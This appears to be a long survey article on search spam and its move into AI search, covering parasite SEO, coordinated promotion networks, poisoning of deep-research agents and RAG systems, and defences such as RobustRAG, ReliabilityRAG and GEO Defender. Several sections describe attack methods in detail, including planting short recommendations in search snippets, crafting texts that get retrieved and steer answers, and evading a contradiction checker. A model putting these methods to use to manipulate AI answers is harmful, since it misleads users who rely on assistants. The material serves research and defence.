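This lets site owners rent out their site's reputation. A coupon company can pay to put its pages on a newspaper's website, where they outrank those of a rival that runs its own site. People in the trade call this parasite SEO, and Google calls it site reputation abuse. Microsoft's Bing team wrote in 2019 that the practice was not much different from buying links.

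Google banned the practice in March 2024, after more than 1,000 complaints from users. In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) stated that the host's involvement or oversight made no difference to whether a hosted page was legitimate. Google has since changed that policy, and reviewers now ask whether the host contributed enough for the page to count as part of its site. Google says it is unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher helps to edit and links to from its home page, but likely to act against an unsigned article on CBD oils that a business publication has copied from an online marketplace.

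Publishers see hosting third-party content as an ordinary source of income. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy in November 2025 and described hosting as "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Since 30 August 2026, Google has not applied these penalties to searches made in the European Economic Area. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says it may instead rank the hosted section separately from the rest of the site, so the section no longer benefits from the site's reputation. The policy exempts forums and comment sections, where anyone can use the host's reputation for free.

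### Private blog networks

Other spammers build their own reputable-looking sites. A private blog network is a group of websites that one operator owns and uses to sell links. Operators prefer domains that unrelated sites already link to, so a system like TrustRank would give these networks some trust that it would not give an isolated link farm.

For *Purchased Fame* (2019), Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues bought 12 link packages for $6 to $86 each. Nine of the packages included links from private blog networks. The expensive packages raised one commercial measure of link strength, mostly for a short time, but did not noticeably improve the sites' positions on Google. On Bing, however, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place.

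The researchers also used the purchases to investigate the networks. To find likely customers, they followed the other links on 50 of the sites that had linked to them. Then they looked for more sites that linked to the same customers. They labelled the first 1,027 results by hand and repeated the process, which led to another 52,777 sites.

The first classifier classified each site using only its own pages, with measures such as how similar the pages looked and how many words the links contained. In tests, 87.7% of the sites it flagged belonged to a private blog network, and it found 73.8% of all the network sites. A second classifier used these results to examine which customers the sites shared, and both figures rose to about 98%. It identified 3,552 network sites in the larger collection.

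An operator can redesign a page to look more natural, but still has to link to the customers, because they paid for those links. When Van Goethem and colleagues grouped sites that shared at least 12 customers, the three largest groups had 540, 460 and 330 sites.

### Research agents return to the same pages

Companies were already using Reddit for parasite SEO before AI search became common. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described companies that used AI and bought accounts to get their products into Reddit posts, which could rank high on Google within minutes. By June 2026, some companies were also targeting chatbots with their posts. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and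 hormone replacement therapy because sellers were using the community to influence AI answers.

A deep-research agent is an AI system that breaks a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, so searching more widely may not protect an assistant.

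The researchers wrote 176 questions in 11 groups. The questions in each group covered one topic, such as how to cancel a broadband contract, in different words. The researchers put the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google's search results and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit.

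Each agent retrieved at least one of these pages for more than one question in at least ten of the 11 groups. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. The overlap was smallest for weight-loss supplements, where at most one such page came up for more than one question. The researchers chose topics on which people tend to ask each other for advice, so the figures do not describe web searches in general.

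### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues tested what a planted comment could do by altering search results before they reached the agent. For each agent and topic, they picked the page with user-generated content that the agent had retrieved most often in normal runs. Whenever that page appeared in the results, they added about 13 words to its snippet, which usually had about 25. The added words recommended an invented product or business, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. They changed nothing on the live web, and the attack had no effect if the search did not return the page.

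The chance that a report names the invented product is

P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named, if page retrieved)

| Agent | Page retrieved | Product named, if page retrieved | Product named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 38% to 51%, shown in the middle column, counts only the runs in which the agent saw the altered page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of the reports named the product. Altering three pages instead of one raised this to between 33% and 46%, mainly because the agents were more likely to retrieve at least one altered page.

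Success also depended on the topic. When the altered page came up, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in 67% of reports, and STORM named it in all of them. Co-STORM named an invented cryptocurrency in 30% of reports, and STORM never did. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so these percentages are rough.

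Snippets favour the attacker because 13 words make up about a third of the altered text. The researchers therefore also tested full Reddit threads, which had a median length of about 1,000 words, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. Even so, 30% to 53% of reports named the product when the agents retrieved an altered thread, and 18% to 31% did overall.

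After the first version of the paper drew attention to the problems on Reddit, the researchers added a test on medical supplements. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts and planted recommendations for a nonexistent compound. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. The questions were more varied than those in the main test, which may be why the altered pages came up less often.

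### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated attacker had some advantages over a real one. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages by looking at the agents' own searches, which an outsider would have to guess, and they could see 80% of the questions when they wrote the planted text. A real comment would also have to get past moderators and stay up until Google indexed it, neither of which the experiment measured. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and newer models may be harder to fool.

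The researchers did not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research. Those agents search from their companies' servers, so testing them would have required posting fake recommendations on the public web, which the researchers considered unethical. They could only count the links in the finished reports.

User-generated content made up 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Gemini's agent, which cited one YouTube video on cancelling a broadband contract for 19 different questions. It made up only three of the 748 citations (0.4%) from OpenAI's agent, though that agent may have read more such pages than it cited. These counts suggest that an attacker would have more opportunities with Gemini, but they don't show that either agent would have repeated a planted recommendation.

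### Blocking, screening and perplexity

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and so kept out any text planted on them. The average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An AI grader's average score for the reports fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

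The researchers think these numbers understate the harm because the grader mainly responds to how well the language model writes, and the measure of variety does not capture what is distinctive about first-hand experience. This is plausible, since someone who wants to cancel a contract may learn more from other customers than from the company's help page. But nobody asked people to compare the reports, so the true loss is unknown. A blocklist also misses any unlisted site that accepts public posts.

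Another common defence is to filter out unpredictable text, which has a high perplexity score. This works against some older attacks that used computer-generated strings of odd words. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones of similar length. On the main test, the planted snippets scored 3.29 on average and the genuine ones 3.51, because a language model had written the planted text in more fluent, predictable prose than real posts. A filter that removed the least predictable text would discard real people's posts and keep the adverts.

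Reversing the filter would not help much. Given one planted snippet and one genuine one, the reversed filter would correctly pick the planted one about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. It would also penalise people who write well.

A developer could instead have a language model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-generated content would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch.

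Checking the finished report did not work either. Reports with a planted recommendation were more similar to their clean versions than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. That comparison was lenient because the clean reports answered differently worded questions, and two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, a sentence about one more restaurant does not look out of place in a list of restaurants. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang says moderators face the same problem, because people do recommend good restaurants and a moderator cannot forbid it.

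### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

A single comment leaves investigators little evidence, but a company that plants articles for many clients leaves more. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such operation in China, where agencies openly sell GEO. They ordered two articles about a made-up company from one of these agencies. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360. These were the only articles in the study that the researchers knew for certain were paid for.

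They used the two accounts that had published the articles to find others:

1. Collect the titles of an account's articles and have a language model pick out the names of likely clients.
2. Keep the names that are distinctive and that ordinary writers rarely mention.
3. Search the platforms for each name and list every account that has used it in a title. This step also covered Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.
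4. Accept an account if it was active in 2025 or later and shows at least one sign of coordination. It might promote several clients, share an identical or similar title for the same client with another account, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
5. Repeat the process with the accepted accounts.

Van Goethem and colleagues had studied private blog networks in much the same way. In both studies, the researchers bought a service as a starting point and then followed its customers.

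The search found 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues analysed the articles of 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion. Only 11% of these articles named an identified client in the title. The researchers inferred that the rest were paid promotion from the wording of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 of the Bilibili articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

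The test of the account rule gives only weak evidence that the rule works. Of the 65 accounts that the rule accepted in a hand-checked sample, 60 (92%) belonged to the network. But 65 of the 72 accounts in the whole sample (90%) belonged to it, so accepting every account would have done almost as well. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. Some of the 3,755 accounts may therefore be ordinary too, although the search also missed some that belong to the network. The researchers estimate that it found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that name searches could reach.

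### How the accounts work together

The accounts have hardly any readers, and the median one on Bilibili has nine followers. Many use names that sound like news outlets or experts, and they mix reposted news with their promotional articles. In this network, 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients promote ordinary products and services, such as cosmetics, pet food and exam preparation, whereas search spam in China has mostly advertised gambling, counterfeit goods and the like.

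As Chinese assistants began to search the web, listicles, which rank products or services in a category, became more common on the main group of Bilibili accounts. They grew from 16% of the group's promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts.

To test for coordination, the researchers took each week in which an account promoted a client and checked whether another account promoted the same client that week. For the typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, another account did so in 61.5% of those weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted each account's calendar at random. This result could have been circular, because posting in bursts was one of the signs they had used to find accounts. So they repeated the test without the accounts that had qualified on that sign alone, and the pattern remained.

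The accounts also reused each other's titles. One title pattern for top-ten lists of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly published posts with the same titles, typically 32 minutes apart.

### The network in AI answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Nine questions asked for recommendations in categories where the network had clients. The researchers then checked whether each of the 1,580 cited pages that could still be opened came from the network.

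| What counts as a network page | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| The author is a network account | 4.5% |
| As above, or the title or byline matches the network's articles, as in copies on other sites | 7.2% |
| As above, or the page names the client in question | 20% |

The first figure is probably too low because it misses copies, and the last is too high because it includes genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network most, at 18% by the strictest count and 38% by the loosest. ChatGPT cited no pages by network accounts, but 16% of the pages it cited met the loosest definition. All these shares would be lower for everyday questions, since the researchers asked about categories the network was advertising in.

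In a second test, they chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants for recommendations in each client's category. The assistants named the client in 52% of the 334 answers and a leading brand in the category in 68%. The test does not show that the network caused the clients' result, which seems good for lesser-known brands. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the articles, and some of the clients also had genuine press coverage. The gap between clients and leading brands is also uncertain, because with only 14 questions the data are consistent with anything from a 37-point lead for the leading brands to a 7-point lead for the clients.

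Clients that published more articles were not named more often, as they should have been if each article made an assistant a little more likely to name the client. The correlation between articles published and mentions was −0.26 among the 14 clients, which could easily be chance, and almost exactly zero in a separate test of 40 others. A few well-placed articles may account for all the effect, or mentions may depend mainly on something else, such as the category. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in at most 17% in four others.

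In the first test, the assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming it, and in 15% of answers that cited no such page. The pages may have influenced the answers, but a brand that is already well known would also tend to appear in both.

The assistants did not repeat everything the network published. Wenxin twice repeated a ranking that put one client first among bicycle makers, but Google's AI Overviews ranked an established rival first and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked whether another client, a stock-advice company, was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. The agencies were more successful at promoting themselves. When the researchers asked which GEO agencies were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network.

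### China's response and the network's new titles

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend an invented product as the best in its category within days. This was only a demonstration, but it is better evidence of cause and effect than the naming rates, because an invented product has no other coverage that could explain the recommendation.

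Chinese law already required advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and a 2024 guide applied the rule to promotional articles online. On 30 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. In a bulletin on 2 September, it named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. Tang and colleagues say these measures targeted individual agencies and articles.

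After the programme used ranked lists as its example, the network began to publish fewer of them. The share of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles that posed or answered a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts posting promotional articles each month did not fall after the broadcast.

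The bicycle maker's campaign changed later and much faster. It had involved 188 accounts and 1,185 articles since June 2024. Most of its articles were still rankings in the months after the broadcast, but in early September, 71 of 80 were not. Many of these were presented as corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. More than half of the accounts behind the new titles had posted rankings for the same brand in August. The change came at about the same time as the regulator's bulletin, but it is impossible to tell from the titles whether the bulletin prompted it.

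A filter trained in 2025 to recognise ranking titles would have missed many of these articles. The connections between accounts were more stable. Groups of accounts still promoted the same clients together and copied each other's titles. Van Goethem and colleagues found something similar in private blog networks, where shared customers identified the sites more reliably than their pages did.

Tang and colleagues accepted only accounts that showed signs of coordination, so an agency that had learned to hide those signs would not be in their data. Such an agency could use each account for one client, write every title from scratch and spread the articles over several weeks. It would then need many more accounts and much more writing to serve the same number of clients, so looking for coordination should at least make the service more expensive to run.

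### Who has the account data?

Tang and colleagues worked from public information, mainly titles, dates and account names. The platforms can see much more, including each account's devices and internet connections and the posts that moderators have removed. Reddit told 404 Media that it has systems to detect coordinated manipulation and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. A volunteer moderator mostly sees one community and may not notice that the same account is promoting other products elsewhere.

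The company behind an assistant usually sees only the page. It can notice that two sites carry the same article, but it has to look up the account's history to learn that the author has promoted dozens of unrelated clients. Often there is no account to look up, because most of the assistants in the study reached the network mainly through copies on other websites, which may not show who first published the article. Developers who train models on archived pages have the same problem, since the archive stores the pages but not the platform's records about their authors.

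Baidu is better placed to check an author's history before citing an article, because it runs both Baijiahao and Wenxin. Yet Wenxin cited the network more than any other assistant did, and 27% of its citations in the first test came from Baijiahao. The study does not show whether Baidu screens these accounts, but having the data evidently did not keep Wenxin from citing the network.

Account data would also help little against the attack that Zhang and colleagues simulated. The attack needs only one comment in one popular thread, so a restaurant owner could post it from an old personal account without coordinating with anyone.

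## Combining retrieved pages so that a few false ones cannot decide the answer

A single planted comment can be very hard to tell from an honest one, but it appears on only one of the pages an assistant reads. If the assistant repeated only claims that several pages support, an attacker would have to plant the same claim on several pages. Researchers have built defences on this idea since 2024, including one with a mathematical guarantee. That guarantee holds only if few of the retrieved pages are false, so it may fail when one person writes many false pages.

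### Five planted texts among 2.7 million

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attack that set off this research, targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model reads retrieved documents before it answers. The researchers picked questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive. They then wrote short texts in which one part resembles the question, so that the system retrieves the text, and the other leads the model to the false answer.

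With five of these texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attack did not require access to the model or the retrieval system. Five texts are a tiny share of the collection, but they can be most of what the model is given to answer from. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

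### One vote per page

An ordinary system puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, where a single page can contain an instruction to ignore the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a four-step defence that keeps the pages apart.

1. Show the model one page at a time and ask it to answer from that page alone, or to say that it doesn't know.
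2. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing.
3. Discard keywords with too few votes.
4. Ask the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords, without the pages.

For short answers, the number of votes a keyword needs is

min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of pages that gave an answer. If all ten pages answer, a keyword needs two votes. For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues used a stricter rule that requires four votes out of ten.

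Suppose someone asks for the world's highest mountain. The honest pages all say Everest, and the planted ones all say Fuji.

| Planted pages out of ten | Votes for Everest | Votes for Fuji | Kept if two votes are needed | Kept if four votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Everest | Everest |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | both | Everest |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | both | both |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | both | Fuji |

Neither rule lets through a claim made by only one planted page, but both let through a claim that five planted pages agree on. The model then has to choose between two words without seeing the pages. The stricter rule withstands more planted pages but also requires more honest pages to agree.

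Real search results rarely contain nine pages with the right answer. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retrieved Google results for three sets of factual questions and found that on average only 19% to 31% of the texts, or about two or three in ten, contained the correct answer. If three honest pages and one planted page give an answer and the other six give none, the formula requires only 0.8 votes, so the planted claim passes with a single vote. Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold when few pages give an answer because a fixed one could remove every keyword.

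Keywords lose too much information in a long answer, so RobustRAG has a second version that combines the pages while the model is writing. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token from each page separately, and the system adds up the estimates. A page can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without any pages.

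### What the proof guarantees

Xiang and colleagues can prove for a given question that a limited number of planted pages cannot make the answer wrong. For example, if ten pages all give an answer, the threshold is two votes and an attacker plants one page, that page pushes the lowest-ranked honest page off the list and leaves nine. The planted page can add one vote to any word but cannot remove the votes of those nine.

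A word with at least two votes from the nine honest pages therefore always stays, and a word with none is always dropped. The attacker can decide only whether words with exactly one honest vote stay. The researchers try every combination of those words, have the model answer from each, and take the worst result. If that answer is correct, no single planted page could have made the system get this question wrong, however much the attacker knew about the defence.

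The calculation requires the correct answer and a set of pages known to be honest, so it can measure a system on test questions, but users can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe. The table shows the results for questions about current news, with the small model Mistral 7B and one planted page among ten Google results.

| | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | RobustRAG, token probabilities |
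|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 69% | 71% | 62% |
| Success of PoisonedRAG | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Correct under any possible attack | 0% | 38% | 37% |

The last row is much lower than the accuracy under PoisonedRAG (72% with keywords) because it counts only questions for which the researchers could rule out every attack.

Xiang and colleagues also asked for short biographies. Without an attack, the average quality score fell from 78 out of 100 to 65 with keywords and 71 with the better of two token-probability settings. The keyword version makes eleven model calls per answer instead of one, but most of them involve a single page, so answers took only 1.6 to 3.7 times as long. The researchers did not test questions that require facts from several pages, which are difficult for a system that reads each page alone.

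### One author behind many pages

The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted pages, which was one of the ten retrieved pages in the main tests. When five of the ten were planted, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues consider a low limit realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites.

Link farms exploited the small score that PageRank gave every page, and RobustRAG has a similar weakness because it gives every retrieved page a vote. It counts each keyword only once per page, so repeating a keyword within a page doesn't help an attacker, but it does not check whether two pages have the same author. Security researchers call it a sybil attack when one person poses as many independent participants to outvote the rest.

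An attacker has to get their pages retrieved, and a model reads only a few. This is hard on a subject with many good pages, but much easier in a data void, where there are few. Coordinated accounts can also exceed a cap of one page in ten on topics they advertise. The promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced supplied almost two in ten of the pages that Baidu's assistant Wenxin cited on such topics.

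### Giving higher-ranked pages more weight

One possible fix is to give some pages more influence than others. Xiang and colleagues avoided relying on search rank because attackers can manipulate it. Three of them later worked with Shen on ReliabilityRAG, which uses rank because, they argue, search engines have spent decades making high positions hard to fake.

ReliabilityRAG also begins by generating a separate answer from each page. A small language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. The main model writes its answer from the full text of those pages, which preserves more information than keywords do.

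In this version, rank only breaks ties. If five honest pages support one answer and five planted pages support another, the system picks the answer given by the top search result. If the planted pages outnumber the honest ones, the system picks their answer wherever they rank.

For longer lists, rank matters much more. The system draws two pages at random and answers from them, repeats this 20 times, then looks for contradictions among the answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. In a list of 50, the first page gets about 10% of the draws, while the bottom ten together get about 1%. A farm of low-ranked pages therefore has little influence. In one test, a planted page in first place was in the final selection for 61% of questions, compared with 12% in 25th place and less than 1% in last place.

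Without an attack, the system was almost as accurate as an undefended one. With GPT-4o mini and ten pages, it answered 76% of the news questions correctly, compared with 77% for the undefended system. When the top page contained a malicious instruction, it answered 70% correctly, compared with 49%. Its biographies scored 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 81 for the undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG's keyword version. The checks took less than half a second for ten pages and about a second for 50, when the system makes 21 model calls instead of one.

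Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds when the list is long enough and at most a fifth of the relevant pages are planted. The proof assumes that the contradiction checker's mistakes are independent. But the checker would probably make the same mistake on five planted pages with similar wording, so the guarantee may be weaker against a coordinated group.

The team tried one attack to get past the checker. If the correct answer is A, the planted page makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker rarely marks as contradicting A. With this attack, a top-ranked planted page was selected for 72% of questions, up from 61%, but accuracy did not fall because the model often ended up answering A anyway. A seller, however, might be content with "A or B". A page that praises one restaurant does not contradict a page that praises another, so a contradiction check could miss an advert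 in a list of recommendations. RobustRAG would drop a restaurant that only one page mentions, but it would also drop honest ones, as a similar rule did in Luo and Chen's tests.

The researchers also reordered Google's short extracts with a model that scores relevance, rather than using Google's ranking as the measure of reliability, because the extracts often cut off the useful part. They then placed the planted page at a chosen position. The results show what happens to a planted page at each rank, not how hard it is to reach that rank on a live search engine.

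A system could instead weight pages by the reliability of their source. With scores like TrustRank's, a hundred new sites without links from trusted ones would add nothing to the vote. ReliabilityRAG can use such scores, but its experiments used only rank. Source scores would also do little against several posts by one person on a trusted forum.

### Grouping pages that look alike

Another approach looks for signs that pages have a common origin. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) converts each retrieved page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the pages into two groups by similarity. Texts written to push one answer to one question tend to end up close together. The system removes such a group if its pages also share a lot of wording. The wording check is meant to avoid discarding genuine pages that were grouped with a single planted one.

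In a second stage, the model first writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question. It then compares this with the remaining pages, discards material that conflicts or seems irrelevant, and chooses whether to answer from the pages or from its training.

The second stage provides most of the protection when only one page is planted. On questions that require combining facts, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, 54% after grouping alone and 13% after both stages. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 78%. The same model could answer 57% of these questions without any pages, so it often had a correct answer to compare them with. It would not have one for questions about a new event or an obscure local business.

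Shen and colleagues argue against assuming that planted pages will form a separate group, because an attacker can make them resemble honest ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a related defence, starts from the observation that planted texts often share phrasing or a template. That reasonably describes texts from one automated attack, but an attacker who knows about the filter could vary the style.

Removing a whole group can also discard honest pages, since many news sites publish the same agency report. A milder rule would count related pages as one vote. If seven pages from one network contradict three independent honest pages, the vote changes from 7–3 to 1–3. The agency report would still count, but only once. The network could respond by disguising the connections between its pages, but an assistant that is given only the text would miss most of them even without the disguise.

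### Seven defences compared

Papers on defences use different models, questions and numbers of planted pages, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. The model, GPT-4o mini, read five texts per question from a fixed collection and gave short factual answers. The table shows results for the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into Google.

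| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers when another attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 95% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% |

AstuteRAG compares the pages with the model's own knowledge, and InstructRAG has the model explain which pages are useful. The last column comes from a different attack that had no effect on the undefended system, so it shows roughly how much each defence worsens performance on ordinary questions. By that measure, the two strongest defences lose 15 to 17 percentage points. TrustRAG's own tests showed a much smaller loss, or none.

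Judging by the benchmark's retrieval scores, nearly all of the five texts the model read were planted, far more than RobustRAG's guarantee covers. TrustRAG's 68% must have come largely from the model's own knowledge, because there was hardly any honest text to draw on. This result shows that a model can benefit from ignoring bad pages, but not that it can tell which pages to trust.

The researchers found that adding more texts with the correct answers to the collection worked better than most of the defences. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate against the undefended system from 62% to 11%, and a larger addition reduced it to 3%. Adding these texts was less effective against an attack designed to get the most out of each planted text, whose success rate fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

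### Manipulated pages that say nothing false

Voting and contradiction checks look for claims that other pages do not support, so they are little use against a page whose owner has rewritten it to appeal to a model without changing the facts. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defence against this kind of generative engine optimization.

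The researchers took ten web pages for each query and rewrote one of them with one of seven published GEO methods. The defence first uses a small model to rank the ten pages and keep the top five. The researchers trained this model to rank a rewritten page below its original and below another relevant page. The main model then receives the five pages and written guidance on choosing sources, which another model compiled from earlier successes and failures. Only the small ranking model needs training, and each answer still takes only one call to the main model.

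The table gives averages for five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote full answers with citations. The last column shows how much the answers used the other pages, compared with when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of the other pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
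| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

Ratings of answer quality hardly changed. On GPT-5.5, the ranking model alone cut use of the rewritten page from 45% to 10%. The guidance alone did about as well but made GPT-5.5 use fewer of the other pages. The defence also worked against four GEO methods that Li and colleagues had left out of its training. However, all seven methods already existed, and their designers were not trying to evade GEO Defender. Li and colleagues also put the rewritten pages directly into the list of ten, so they did not test whether a live search would have found them.

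Some of the 50.3% would have occurred without manipulation, because the system kept half of the pages and might have kept the original version of the rewritten page. GEO Defender is trained to rank the rewritten version below the original, which does more than cancel the advantage from rewriting. The test counted every rewritten page as an attack, so it does not show what would happen to an honest business that used the same methods to make an accurate page clearer.

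## Google's enforcement and the economics of spam

RobustRAG and GEO Defender limit the harm a manipulated page can do to an answer, but they do not stop its owner from trying again. Search engines also penalise sites, which can make spam less profitable. Two studies of illegal online shops in the early 2010s measured the effects of such penalties and other measures. The sellers usually recovered within days or months. Action against their bank accounts, which are hard to replace, seems to have hurt them more than the loss of web addresses.

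### Policies, penalties and appeals

Google's spam policies list the tactics it forbids. Its automated systems demote pages that seem to break the rules, without telling the site's owner. A human reviewer can also impose a "manual action", which lowers the ranking of some or all of a site's pages or removes them from the results. Google then notifies the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for a review.

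The notice helps honest owners, who may not know that a hacker has added spam to their site. Spammers also learn from it that Google has caught them, so they can stop wasting effort on that site and start another.

A site owner can use an appeal to reverse a mistaken penalty, but not to change a rule they consider unfair, such as Google's ban on site reputation abuse, which the European Commission began investigating in 2025.

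### When a lost site is worth replacing

A spammer who loses a site will replace it if the next one is likely to earn more than it costs:

daily profit × days before removal > cost of a replacement

A search engine can reduce a spam site's daily profit by demoting the site, or shorten the site's life by detecting it sooner. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who studied the spam business, used a similar comparison to argue that shutting down domains would probably never work, because a new domain costs less than the profit a spammer expects from it. He made an exception for shutting down the bank accounts through which spammers took card payments.

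### Counterfeit handbags

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. A fake of a $2,400 handbag sold for about $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. The sellers relied on doorways, which are pages that rank well in search and send visitors to a shop. Most doorways were on hacked sites.

From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers checked Google's top 100 results every day for searches about 16 brands and product types. They found 2.8 million spam results, which sent users through 27,008 doorway sites to 7,484 shops. A classifier trained on the pages' code attributed 58% of the results to 52 campaigns. For the five worst-affected brands, spam peaked at between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results.

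The researchers estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which were assigned in sequence. If a test order gets number 500 and another a week later gets number 570, customers have started about 70 orders in between. Some customers will have left without paying, so the method gives an upper limit on sales. The researchers placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and compared the results with each campaign's presence on Google.

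Orders rose and fell with search visibility. The clearest case was KEY, a campaign with 97 shops. In mid-December 2013 most of its pages disappeared from the top 100 search results, and Google labelled half of the rest as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and then the shops stopped processing them. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them.

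A smaller demotion may have little effect. Another campaign had almost no pages in the top ten for most of March 2014. It still had hundreds in the top 100, though, and its orders remained steady.

Google's warning labels had even less effect. They appeared on only 2.5% of the spam results, partly because Google usually labelled just a site's home page and the spam was often on other pages. The doorways that Google labelled had already been active for 13 to 32 days on average before they got the label.

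### Seizing the shops' domains

Brand owners can ask a court to give them control of a shop's domain. Two firms working for brand owners seized nearly 40,000 domains this way in a little over two years, but only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study (3.9%) lost their domains.

| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Shops whose domains the firm seized | 214 | 76 |
| Average time before the seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
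| Shops that the campaign replaced | 130 | 57 |
| Average time until the replacement | 7 days | 15 days |

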